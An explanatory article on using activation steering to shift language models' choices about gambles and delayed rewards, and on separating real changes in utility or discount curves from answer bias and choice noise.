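# Activation steering of risk attitudes and time preferences in language models

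## Risk attitudes, time preferences and how activations are steered

Activation steering changes a language model's output without retraining by adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it runs. The model's weights don't change, and the intervention ends when the vector is no longer added. Early experiments in 2023 targeted properties such as sentiment and topic. Mostly in 2025 and 2026, researchers have applied the technique to two kinds of decision that economists and psychologists have measured in people for decades: whether to take a gamble or a sure amount, and whether to take a reward now or a larger one later.

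Adding the right vector to a model's activations can change its choices about risk and delay, but it is much less clear what causes the new choices. Economists describe how someone chooses with a few curves, including one for the value of money and one for how value falls with delay. A steered model might choose as if one of these curves had moved, or it might just favor whichever option is listed second or choose erratically. Almost all the evidence comes from models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and edit their internals.

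### Gambles and utility curves

A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50, the sum of each payoff times its probability. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, converts each payoff into a utility, its subjective value to the chooser, before averaging. The function for this conversion is the utility curve, u.

With a straight curve, u(x) = x, the chooser values the flip at exactly $50. If the curve bends, as in u(x) = √x, the $100 prize has a utility of 10, zero dollars a utility of 0, and the flip an expected utility of 5. The sure amount with a utility of 5 is $25. Economists call this the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble. A chooser with this curve would swap the flip for $30 in cash, although the flip pays $50 on average. With a curve that bends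 the other way, u(x) = x², the certainty equivalent rises to about $71.

A chooser whose certainty equivalent lies below the expected value is risk averse, and one whose certainty equivalent lies above it is risk seeking. In this theory, risk attitudes come entirely from the curvature of the utility function, not from a dislike of uncertainty itself. For the square-root chooser, the first $50 adds about 7.1 units of utility and the second only 2.9, so the chance of gaining the second $50 does not make up for the risk of losing the first.

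Researchers cannot observe a utility curve directly, so they infer it from choices. But a person or a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. This randomness, called choice noise, makes choices depend less on the values of the options.

### Losses and distorted probabilities

People depart from expected utility theory in regular ways, and the best-known description of how they depart from it is prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the form that most later work fits to data. Their value function takes gains and losses as its input, counted from a reference point, where the classical theory takes final wealth:

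v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. An exponent below 1 makes the curve flatten as gains or losses grow, so it is concave for gains and convex for losses. A sure gain of $50 has a value of 31 and an even chance of winning $100 has a value of 29, so the chooser takes the sure gain. A sure loss of $50 has a value of −70 and an even chance of losing $100 has a value of −65, so the same chooser gambles. Whether this person is risk averse therefore depends on whether the choice involves gains or losses.

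The factor 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, usually written λ (lambda), which is how many times more a loss weighs than a gain of equal size. In the raw answers, the median student accepted an even chance of losing $100 only when the other outcome was a gain of about $202.

Probabilities bend too. Prospect theory replaces each stated probability p with a decision weight, which for a simple gamble is

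w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, and a 90% chance as about 71%. This probability weighting helps to explain why the median student priced a 5% chance of $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, and a 95% chance of $100 at only $78.

Different combinations of these parts can produce nearly the same price for a gamble. The median student valued an even chance of $100 at $36. A utility curve with exponent 0.68 and undistorted probabilities gives that price, and the much straighter curve with exponent 0.88, combined with the weighting function above, comes within about a dollar of it. An experimenter cannot tell the two explanations apart from this gamble alone. Similarly, if a steering vector lowers the price a model puts on a coin flip, the model has become more cautious about that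 flip, but the experimenter needs other gambles to find out why.

### Sooner against later

A discount curve shows how a reward's present value falls as the delay gets longer. The simplest curve is exponential. A reward A after a delay t has a present value of A · e^(−kt), so each month of waiting removes the same percentage of the remaining value. The hyperbolic curve, A / (1 + kt), falls steeply at first and then levels off.

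A survey by the economist Richard Thaler shows how much the two curves can differ. Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now (described in Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). The table compares the median answers with the predictions of both curves, with k chosen so that each curve passes through the one-year answer.

| Delay | Median answer | Exponential curve | Hyperbolic curve |
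|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | $16.58 | $17.92 |
| One year | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Ten years | $100 | about $2.5 million | $365 |

The exponential and hyperbolic curves differ by little more than a dollar at one month. At ten years, the exponential curve predicts that people would require an absurdly large amount to wait, and even the hyperbolic curve predicts too much. People's answers imply annual interest rates of 345% over the first month and 19% over ten years.

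Exponential and hyperbolic discounters also differ in how consistent their preferences are over time. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would also rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discounter can hold both preferences, but an exponential discounter can't, because adding 30 days to both options shrinks their values by the same factor. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) describes the measured discount curves of humans and animals as steeper than exponential at short delays and shallower at long ones, whether or not a hyperbola fits them exactly.

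Researchers studying language models often report the indifference multiplier instead of the curve. For a given delay, this is the ratio of the later amount of money to the immediate amount at which the chooser is indifferent between them. In the table's second column, it is 1.33 for a one-month delay and 6.67 for a ten-year delay. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) uses this measure for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

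Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for wanting satisfaction sooner rather than later, and "time discounting" for caring less about a later reward for any reason, such as doubt that it will arrive. A high multiplier could come from time preference or from another reason for discounting. People's discount rates also depend on the stakes: in another set of Thaler's questions, the annual rate was 139% for $15 and 29% for $3,000. A single discount curve is therefore a rough summary even of human choices, and a steered model that doesn't follow one isn't necessarily stranger than people are.

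### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current models are transformers, which process every token through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vector has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt offers a sure amount as option A and a gamble as option B, the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" are a measure of the model's choice.

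Steering changes the stream partway up the stack:

h ← h + αv.

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the dose, which can be positive or negative. The model processes the prompt normally up to the chosen layer, where a few lines of code add αv to h. The remaining layers then run as usual on the result. The code can add the same vector again at the next token. A negative dose pushes the opposite way, so a vector that makes a model bolder at a positive dose should make it more timid at a negative one.

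The steering vector is the same for every gamble. Steering can therefore imitate a change in the utility curve only if later layers combine the vector with the amounts and probabilities in the prompt. If the vector affects the output directly, it favors one answer by a fixed amount.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the residual stream as the model processed a new prompt. In one example, the model then turned a sentence that began with hatred into a declaration of love. One pair of prompts was enough to steer the output, but the difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the two prompts.

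Contrastive activation addition deals with this by averaging. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and ended each one twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and once with the other letter. At the position of the letter they recorded the residual stream a, and averaged the difference over N questions:

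v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, target letter) − a(question, other letter)].

The question text is identical within a pair, so its influence cancels, but the influence of the answer letter cancels only if the set of questions is balanced. The activations cluster by letter as well as by behaviour, so if the target answer were usually "A", v would partly be a direction toward "A". One of the seven behaviours they steered, "myopic reward", was already a crude time preference. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the short-sighted answer was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with the vector added and 0.44 with it subtracted.

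Experimenters still have to choose the layer, the token positions and the steering strength. They usually find the layer by trial and error, and Panickssery and colleagues got the strongest effects at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of positions varies more. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Mráz and Shenk add it at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generates. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, add it at every position, including those that hold the dollar amounts and the probabilities. Steering at those positions can alter how the model represents the gamble as well as how it responds to it, which makes a change in the model's choices harder to interpret.

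Doses are not directly comparable across papers. Zhu and colleagues scale v to length 1 and use doses up to 900 in either direction. Mráz and Shenk also use unit length but stop at 128. Panickssery and colleagues keep v at its natural length, so a dose of 1 means one average difference between the paired answers. It is more useful to compare the size of the push with the length of the stream it is added to. Mráz and Shenk report that the unsteered stream in Qwen3-32B has an average length of 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. Their top dose of 128 is therefore between 36% and 63% of the stream's length, while a dose of 16 is under 8%. When Panickssery and colleagues raised the dose far enough, the model's free text got worse.

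### Where the vector comes from

The "Love" minus "Hate" method can be applied to risk and time with little change. For risk, Zhu and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between words associated with risk and words associated with safety, and used the result as the baseline they hoped to beat. For time, Mráz and Shenk used whole answers. Given a prompt about a project roadmap, for example, one answer might describe what the team can deliver in 30 days, and another where it wants to be in ten years. They averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens and subtracted the short-term mean from the long-term mean. A contrastive vector is any vector made this way, by subtracting the mean activation on one set of texts from the mean on an opposite set.

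Its weakness is that texts differ in ways the experimenter doesn't intend. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more local and reactive, so their direction may capture these differences as well as time horizon.

A behaviour-built direction starts instead from the model's own recorded choices. Zhu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, choose between two gambles over $0, $50 and $100 that differed only in their probabilities. The gamble it chose stayed on, a freshly drawn one replaced the loser, and the procedure ran for 3,000 choices. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a distribution that nobody can write down. Suppose the model switches from the old gamble to the new one with probability

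π(new) / (π(old) + π(new)),

where π measures how attractive it finds each gamble. In the long run, each gamble then turns up among the winners in proportion to its π, and a tally of winners becomes a map of the model's preferences. As a comparison they built a second map by asking the model directly for the certainty equivalent of each gamble.

To turn the map of preferences into a vector, Zhu and colleagues prompted the model to rate each gamble, recorded its activations, and fitted a regression that predicts a gamble's place on the map from those activations. They used Lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, and scaled the resulting coefficient vector to unit length to get v.

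The regression target for such a vector is how much the model likes a gamble, and any chooser who prefers more money to less will like a gamble with a high chance of $100. The coefficients could therefore track a gamble's general attractiveness as well as, or instead of, a taste for risk, and only the model's choices under steering can show which.

Regression weights come from a probe, which is a classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Mráz and Shenk steered with the difference of means even though logistic regression was better at telling long-term from short-term answers on held-out questions, with 99% accuracy against 96%.

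Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so a researcher who finds a feature that responds to gambling, for example, can use its direction as v.

### Random-direction controls

Suppose a model takes more gambles after researchers add a steering vector half as long as its residual stream activation. The vector's direction may have caused the change, but a large enough vector in any direction could also do so by blurring the difference between two options or biasing the model toward one answer letter. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the experiment with a random vector of the same length.

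To make a random vector, the experimenter draws each entry from a normal distribution and rescales the result. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between such a vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in size, so a random vector is nearly orthogonal to the direction under test. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 for Qwen3-4B. In that experiment, steering with random vectors produced no clear, systematic change in how often the model declined to answer.

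Random vectors can also change a model's outputs. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story continuations, a random vector lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high steering strengths. At the lower of those strengths, the learned direction still had a larger effect than the random vector, by 23.7 points upward and 17.8 downward. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes larger Qwen models that drifted toward English when random vectors were added, and recommends judging a steering effect against the model's general sensitivity to any added vector. A single random vector gives a poor estimate of that sensitivity, so a good control needs several.

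*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls, comparing contrastive vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The contrastive vectors increased the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the gains from all three controls were near zero.

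A steering vector that clearly beats random vectors may still not be specific to its target, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) illustrates with simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector reached 0.54 and a random one 0.18, which would normally be enough to pass a comparison with random vectors, but three other structured directions of the same length scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Similarly, a direction for optimism, or for liking large numbers, might change a model's choices as much as a vector meant to carry risk appetite.

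## What a moved utility curve predicts, and how bias and noise differ

Economists have a standard formula for noisy choices between a gamble and a sure amount:

P(risky) = σ(τΔU + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

P(risky) is the probability of choosing the gamble, and ΔU is the gamble's utility minus the utility of the sure amount. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. The sensitivity τ sets how strongly the choice depends on ΔU, so a lower τ means noisier choices. The bias b is a constant push toward the gamble, or away from it if b is negative, whatever the offer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted this formula to the choices of models they had steered toward emotions such as fear.

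A steering vector could make a model gamble more by bending the utility curve, which changes ΔU, or by changing τ or b. Only bending the curve changes the model's risk attitude.

### Three explanations for the same choice

Suppose ΔU is the difference in expected value in dollars, τ is 0.1 and b is zero. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $20 more on average than a sure $50, so the model takes the gamble with probability σ(2) = 0.88. A 30% chance of $100 is worth $20 less than the sure $50, so the model takes it with probability 0.12.

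Suppose that under steering the model takes the bad gamble with probability 0.27. A bias of b = 1 would produce this probability, and so would halving τ to 0.05. Bending the utility curve by raising its exponent from 1 to 1.32 would also produce it, because the utility of the sure $50 falls to 40 when the scale is set so that $100 keeps a utility of 100. The table gives the probability of gambling in each case.

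| Change | 30% of $100, or $50 | 70% of $100, or $50 | 70% of $100, or $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Bias b = 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Sensitivity τ halved | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Utility exponent 1.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

With only the first gamble, an experimenter could not tell the three changes apart. The second gamble distinguishes noise from the other two, because a noisier model takes good gambles less often and bad ones more often. To tell the bias from the bent curve, the experimenter has to change the sure amount. The bent curve lowers the utility of $50 by 10 but that of $90 by only 3, while the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of gambling, ln(P / (1 − P)), for every offer.

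Researchers often summarise steering in a single number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a common one, the slope of the best-fit line through the average log-odds of the target answer at each dose. A bias and a bent utility curve can give the same slope, so the slope alone can't distinguish them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that, for this family of formulas, doubling every utility and halving τ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. No set of choices can therefore distinguish a model whose utilities for money are halved from one that chooses more noisily, unless the experimenter fixes the scale of utility in some other way.

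Raw values of b are also hard to compare between models, because log-odds vary more in some models than in others. When models judged texts in *Represented but misread* (2026), the standard deviation of the log-odds for texts of the same class ranged from 0.61 to 2.89 in models with chat training and other post-training, and from 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models they came from, so a bias of 1 would be large for some of these models and unremarkable for others.

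### Why a constant bias is the explanation to beat

A constant bias is the simplest effect a fixed steering vector could have. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found something close to this in decisions about whether to act. They asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a fixed rule to score how much the tool would help in each question, then fitted a logistic curve to the share of "Yes" answers. The slope of the curve is the sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion.

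In the notation used for gambles, the crossing point is ΔU = −b/τ. With b = 1 and τ = 0.1, the model accepts gambles worth up to $10 less than the sure amount. Halving τ makes choices noisier and, if b stays at 1, moves the crossing point to −$20. In a model with some bias, extra noise alone can therefore look like a greater appetite for risk.

Dong and colleagues steered five of the models and measured the effect on a separate benchmark, When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. The criterion moved toward acting in all five. In one model, however, the shift was no larger than that from random vectors, and in another it did not hold up when they chose the dose on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. They considered only doses that kept sensitivity within 25% of its unsteered value, so the stable sensitivity is partly a result of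 that restriction. In a more informative comparison, on benchmarks with a fixed answer word, they found that adding a constant to that word's score did as well as steering for 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

Some models also have a bias toward the word "No" that is unrelated to acting or gambling. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant acting. A model that is reluctant to act will look reluctant under both wordings, but one that is biased toward "No" will look eager under the reversed one. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a bias toward "No". For gambles, the equivalent check is to swap the order of the options and to ask which one the model would turn down.

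### Gains and losses together

Zhu and colleagues test steering on four gambles that together reveal more about the shape of a utility curve. One is an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and another is a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. The other two replace the gains with losses. Psychologists use such gambles to show a fourfold pattern in people, who tend to take the gamble when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and the sure amount when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely.

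With undistorted probabilities, lowering the exponent of prospect theory's value function from 1 to 0.5 shifts both choices between gains toward the sure option. At an exponent of 1, the 80% chance of $4,000 has a value of 3,200 and beats the sure $3,000. At 0.5, its value is 0.8 × √4,000 = 50.6, less than the sure amount's √3,000 = 54.8. The 5% chance of $100 and the sure $5 have equal values at an exponent of 1, but at 0.5 the chance has a value of 0.5 and the sure $5 a value of 2.2.

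For losses, we multiply the same numbers by −λ, where λ is the loss-aversion factor. Since −50.6λ is better than −54.8λ, and −0.5λ is better than −2.2λ, both loss choices shift toward the gamble. Because λ multiplies both options, its size doesn't affect which is better. Measuring loss aversion therefore requires gambles that mix gains with losses.

Classical expected utility theory predicts something different because it applies the utility curve to final wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call this psychologically unrealistic for small bets. It is even stranger for a language model, which has no wealth unless the prompt specifies some.

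Suppose the prompt gives the model $10,000, and its utility curve changes from a straight line to a square root. The 80% chance of winning $4,000 is then worth a sure $3,146, down from $3,200. The 80% chance of losing $4,000 becomes as bad as a sure loss of $3,281, up from $3,200. Both changes favor the sure option. The two small gambles also change in its favor, but only by about a cent each. The next table shows which option gains from each kind of change.

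| Change | 80% of $4,000, or $3,000 | 5% of $100, or $5 | 80% loss of $4,000, or lose $3,000 | 5% loss of $100, or lose $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect-theory exponent falls from 1 to 0.5 | Sure | Sure | Gamble | Gamble |
| More risk aversion over final wealth | Sure | Sure | Sure | Sure |
| Stronger probability weighting | Sure | Gamble | Gamble | Sure |
| Bias against gambling (b below 0) | Sure | Sure | Sure | Sure |

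The probability weighting row uses Tversky and Kahneman's median weights with a straight value curve. An 80% chance then counts as 61% for gains and 67% for losses, and a 5% chance counts as 13% for gains and 11% for losses.

An average over all four gambles is a poor test for a change in the prospect-theory exponent, because the shifts for gains and losses partly cancel. The table also shows that risk aversion over final wealth and a plain bias against gambling shift every choice in the same direction. The size of the shifts can help tell them apart, since a utility curve that is nearly straight over a $100 range cannot explain a large shift toward the sure $5. A better test is to offer options that no utility curve could make preferable.

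### Options that are worse in every respect

Suppose a gamble pays $10 or $30 with equal chances, and the alternative is a sure $40. Both prizes are below $40, so the gamble is worse under every utility curve that rises with money, even if the probabilities are reweighted. Economists call such an option dominated.

With τ = 0.1 and no bias, the logistic formula gives the dominated gamble a probability of 0.12, so a few such choices are normal even for an unsteered model. More noise raises this probability toward 0.5 but never past it. A bias can raise it past 0.5, and at b = 3 the model takes the dominated gamble 73% of the time. If steering makes a model choose dominated gambles more than half the time, some kind of bias must be present.

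Tak and colleagues used dominated options to test coherence. They told the model to maximise its money and offered it $20 for sure or a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p ranging from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. At 0% the gamble is dominated, and at 100% it dominates the sure amount. A coherent chooser switches from the sure amount to the gamble exactly once between these extremes. A chooser that switches back and forth is noisy, and one that gambles even at 0% is probably biased.

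One of their transcripts shows a violation. They asked Qwen3-4B whether it is morally better to save one life for sure, or to take an action that saves five lives with a 25% chance and three lives otherwise. With a prompt telling it to act afraid, the model calculated that the second action saves 3.5 lives on average, then chose the single life because a fearful person would want certainty. The second action would have saved at least two more people. This transcript used a prompt rather than an added vector. In another transcript, Qwen3-8B with a strong anger vector still chose $30 over $20. Single transcripts can't show how often violations occur, but questions with a dominated option are easy to add to any experiment.

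### When a new taste looks like noise, and noise like a taste

Lowering the exponent also shrinks the utilities. In the choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, ΔU falls from +200 at an exponent of 1 to −4.2 at 0.5. If τ stays at 0.1, the probability of gambling drops from almost 1 to 0.40. The choices then look nearly random, even though the sure amount has a clearly higher utility under the new curve.

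*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that the problem is general. In one example, the choice is between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. The utility function is x^(1−ω) / (1 − ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion, and only choosers with ω below 0.19 prefer the gamble. In the logistic formula with fixed sensitivity, the probability of gambling falls as ω rises to about 0.75, then starts to increase. The same rate of gambling can therefore fit two quite different levels of risk aversion.

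Their remedy is to put the randomness in ω itself, so the chooser's risk aversion varies a little from one choice to the next. In data from 253 people, the usual formula gave an average ω of 0.66 and their alternative gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The usual formula could likewise understate how cautious a steered model has become. In theory, the same problem exists for choices about delays, but in these data it made almost no difference, with estimated discount rates of 0.27 and 0.26.

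Noise can also look like a risk attitude. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) studied price lists, in which a person makes a series of choices between a safer option and a gamble that gets steadily better. They imagine two people with identical tastes, Ann, who never makes mistakes, and Beth, who sometimes does. If Ann takes the safer option in two of ten choices and Beth errs a tenth of the time, Beth takes it in 2.6 choices on average and appears more risk averse than Ann. If Ann takes it in eight choices, Beth takes it in 7.4 on average and appears less risk averse.

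Andersson and colleagues produced both illusions in the same large sample of Danes. Risk aversion went with lower cognitive ability in one list of gambles and with higher ability in the other, and the relation disappeared once they let the amount of noise differ between people. A vector that only made a model noisier could likewise make it seem more or less risk-averse, depending on which gambles the experimenter picked. Andersson and colleagues recommend using balanced lists and estimating the noise separately.

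### Tastes and beliefs

Someone who prefers a sure $35 to an even chance of $100 may have a square-root utility curve, which makes the gamble worth $25 to them. Or they may have a straight curve and expect to win only 30% of the time. Choices alone do not show which explanation is right. Stating the probability in the prompt helps, but a model can still choose as if the probability were different.

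Yamin and colleagues work through the problem with medical diagnosis. Let p be the model's belief that a patient is ill, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed illness. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, and declaring the patient healthy has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Diagnosing illness is therefore the better choice when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

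Suppose a model diagnoses illness in a patient whose actual risk is 20%. It may do so because it treats a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm, or because it treats the two errors as equally bad but overestimates the risk.

To solve this, they asked four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for the probability of illness in each case and, separately, for a decision, which could also be to defer. They then fitted the costs that best explained the decisions given the stated beliefs. Together, the fitted costs and beliefs reproduced 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model.

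When Yamin and colleagues put the true probability into the prompt, the figure rose to between 90% and 99%, but the implied costs also changed. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. If the added probability had only corrected the models' beliefs, its benefit in each setting should have matched the benefit predicted with the old costs. The correlation between the actual and predicted benefits was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 when the prediction also accounted for the new costs.

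These interventions were prompts, but the same difficulty applies to activation steering. A vector that makes a model more optimistic about winning would make it gamble more often without changing its utility curve. Researchers could check for this by asking the steered model to estimate its chance of winning, but the vector may distort that answer too.

### What discounting predicts for delays

With linear utility, a chooser is indifferent between x dollars now and y dollars after a delay t when x = y · D(t), where D(t) is the fraction of value that remains after the delay. The indifference multiplier is y/x, so it equals 1/D(t). This gives

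m(t) = e^(rt) for exponential discounting, and m(t) = 1 + kt for hyperbolic discounting,

where r and k are the discount rates.

Steering that doubles r squares every multiplier, while steering that doubles k doubles the part of each multiplier above 1. In both cases, the multiplier for a very short delay stays close to 1.

A bias behaves differently. Applied to delays, the logistic formula is P(later) = σ(τ(y · D(t) − x) + b), and the multiplier becomes

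m(t) = (1 − b/(τx)) / D(t).

With τ = 0.1, b = −1 and x = $100, a bias toward immediate money raises every multiplier by 10%, even for a delay of an hour. In the table, the starting values of r and k give a multiplier of 1.5 for a one-year delay.

| Chooser | 1 hour | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 57.7 |
| Exponential, r doubled | 1.00 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 3,325 |
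| Hyperbolic | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Hyperbolic, k doubled | 1.00 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Hyperbolic, with bias | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 6.60 |

The bias also makes the multiplier depend on the stakes, adding 33% when the immediate amount is $30 and about 1% when it is $800. People's discount rates vary with the stakes too, so this pattern alone doesn't prove a bias. The one-hour column is the cleaner test.

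The effect of noise on the multiplier depends on how researchers calculate it. Mráz and Shenk offer multipliers from 1 to 100 and derive the indifference point from the share of immediate choices, averaged over that range on a logarithmic scale. A model that chose at random would get a multiplier of √100 = 10 at every delay, which would look like extreme impatience at one hour and, compared with the exponential chooser in the table, like patience at ten years.

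The apparent discount rate also depends on the assumption of linear utility. With a utility of x^ρ, the exponential multiplier becomes e^(rt/ρ). A vector that halved ρ would make the model more risk averse over gains and double its apparent discount rate, even if the way the model treats delay didn't change.

### Checks for a steered model

A model with a new utility curve should still respond to the stakes, gambling more often as the gamble improves relative to the sure amount. Tak and colleagues vary the sure amount from $10 to $100 and set the gamble's expected value between 15% below and 15% above it. A flat response across that range means that the model has lost its sensitivity to the stakes or that a strong bias outweighs it. Their simplest fit sets ΔU equal to the difference in expected value, so any bend in the utility curve appears as a change in τ or b, and estimating the bend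 itself requires a fit that includes the curve's exponent.

One new value of the exponent or the discount rate should then account for many different choices, including some that the experimenter left out of the fit, and should predict them better than a new value of b does. The model should also choose dominated options no more often than before steering.

If steering has moved the utility curve, flipping the sign of the dose should reverse the change in choices. A bias can also pass this test, but extra noise fails it because vectors of either sign would pull choices toward 50%. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied widely between test questions and often ran opposite to the intended direction, so it helps to count how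 many individual choices reverse as well as measuring the average change.

Finally, the change should transfer to tasks unlike those that produced the vector. Such transfer rules out a preference for one answer word if the new task doesn't use that word. It does not rule out every bias, because a general readiness to say yes to things could transfer just as a new utility curve would. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate their own steered answers, and the shift toward acting carried over to six other benchmarks, two of them without yes-or-no answers. Sensitivity hardly changed on the five benchmarks where they could measure it separately.

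## Whether unsteered models have stable risk and time preferences

A steering vector can move a model's utility or discount curve only if the model's choices already follow one. Researchers check this by fitting a formula to some of the model's choices and using it to predict the rest.

Models rank sure outcomes consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religion, animals, countries or policy. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the others on average, and at least 89% for every model and area. Choosing between gambles also requires a model to combine amounts with probabilities.

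### Utility curves fitted to gambles

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted ten families of utility function to models' choices between pairs of gambles. One pair might offer a 60% chance of $500 (otherwise $200) or a 30% chance of $1,000 (otherwise $50). They generated 10,000 pairs with random prizes and probabilities, and used the logistic choice formula with a sensitivity term but no bias term. If a model favors one answer letter, every utility function will therefore fit its choices badly.

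The six models included base models, trained only to predict text, and chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the share of held-out choices that the best curve predicted correctly. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Type | Best family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Epstein–Zin | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Constant relative risk aversion | 75% |
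| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | Epstein–Zin | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | Constant relative risk aversion | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Epstein–Zin | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | Expo-power | 60% |

Some of this accuracy may come from the models often choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, which many curves predict. In a second set of 10,000 pairs, both gambles had the same expected value, so only a model's attitude to risk could give it a reason to prefer one. The best curve's accuracy fell to 83% for the chat version of Llama and 69% for the chat version of Qwen.

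In the published results for the first set, the base and chat versions of Qwen have identical accuracies, to a hundredth of a percentage point, for every family except constant relative risk aversion. This looks like a copying error, which leaves Llama as the only reliable comparison between a base model and its chat version.

Another odd result is that Epstein–Zin predicted 94% of the choices made by the chat version of Llama, while none of the other families in the published results predicted more than 57%. Economists designed the Epstein–Zin formula for consumption spread over time, but with the parameters fitted here it reduces almost exactly to the certainty equivalent implied by the utility function x^(1−ω) / (1−ω) with ω = 3.5. Someone with this utility function would be very cautious, valuing an even chance of $200 or $800 at only about $260.

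Constant relative risk aversion is the same utility function, so with ω = 3.5 it ranks all gambles in the same order. Yet its fit reached only 56%, probably because utilities shrink as described in the previous section. At ω = 3.5, the utilities of $200 and $800 differ by less than a millionth, so the formula gives each option about a 50% chance of being chosen. Certainty equivalents are in dollars and don't shrink this way. A model can therefore have a strong and regular attitude to risk that a standard fit misses. Llama may also have no utility curve at all and mostly compare the smaller prizes, which would produce many of the same choices.

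These differences did not appear when Wang, Li and Chen gave the models a 13-question risk tolerance scale that financial planners use with clients. With neutral instructions, all six scored between 22.7 and 27.8, close to the range for an average person.

### Room to reason

A reasoning model, trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers, has the worst fit in the table. But Wang, Li and Chen limited every answer to 50 tokens and gave this model single-letter examples, so it had almost no room to reason.

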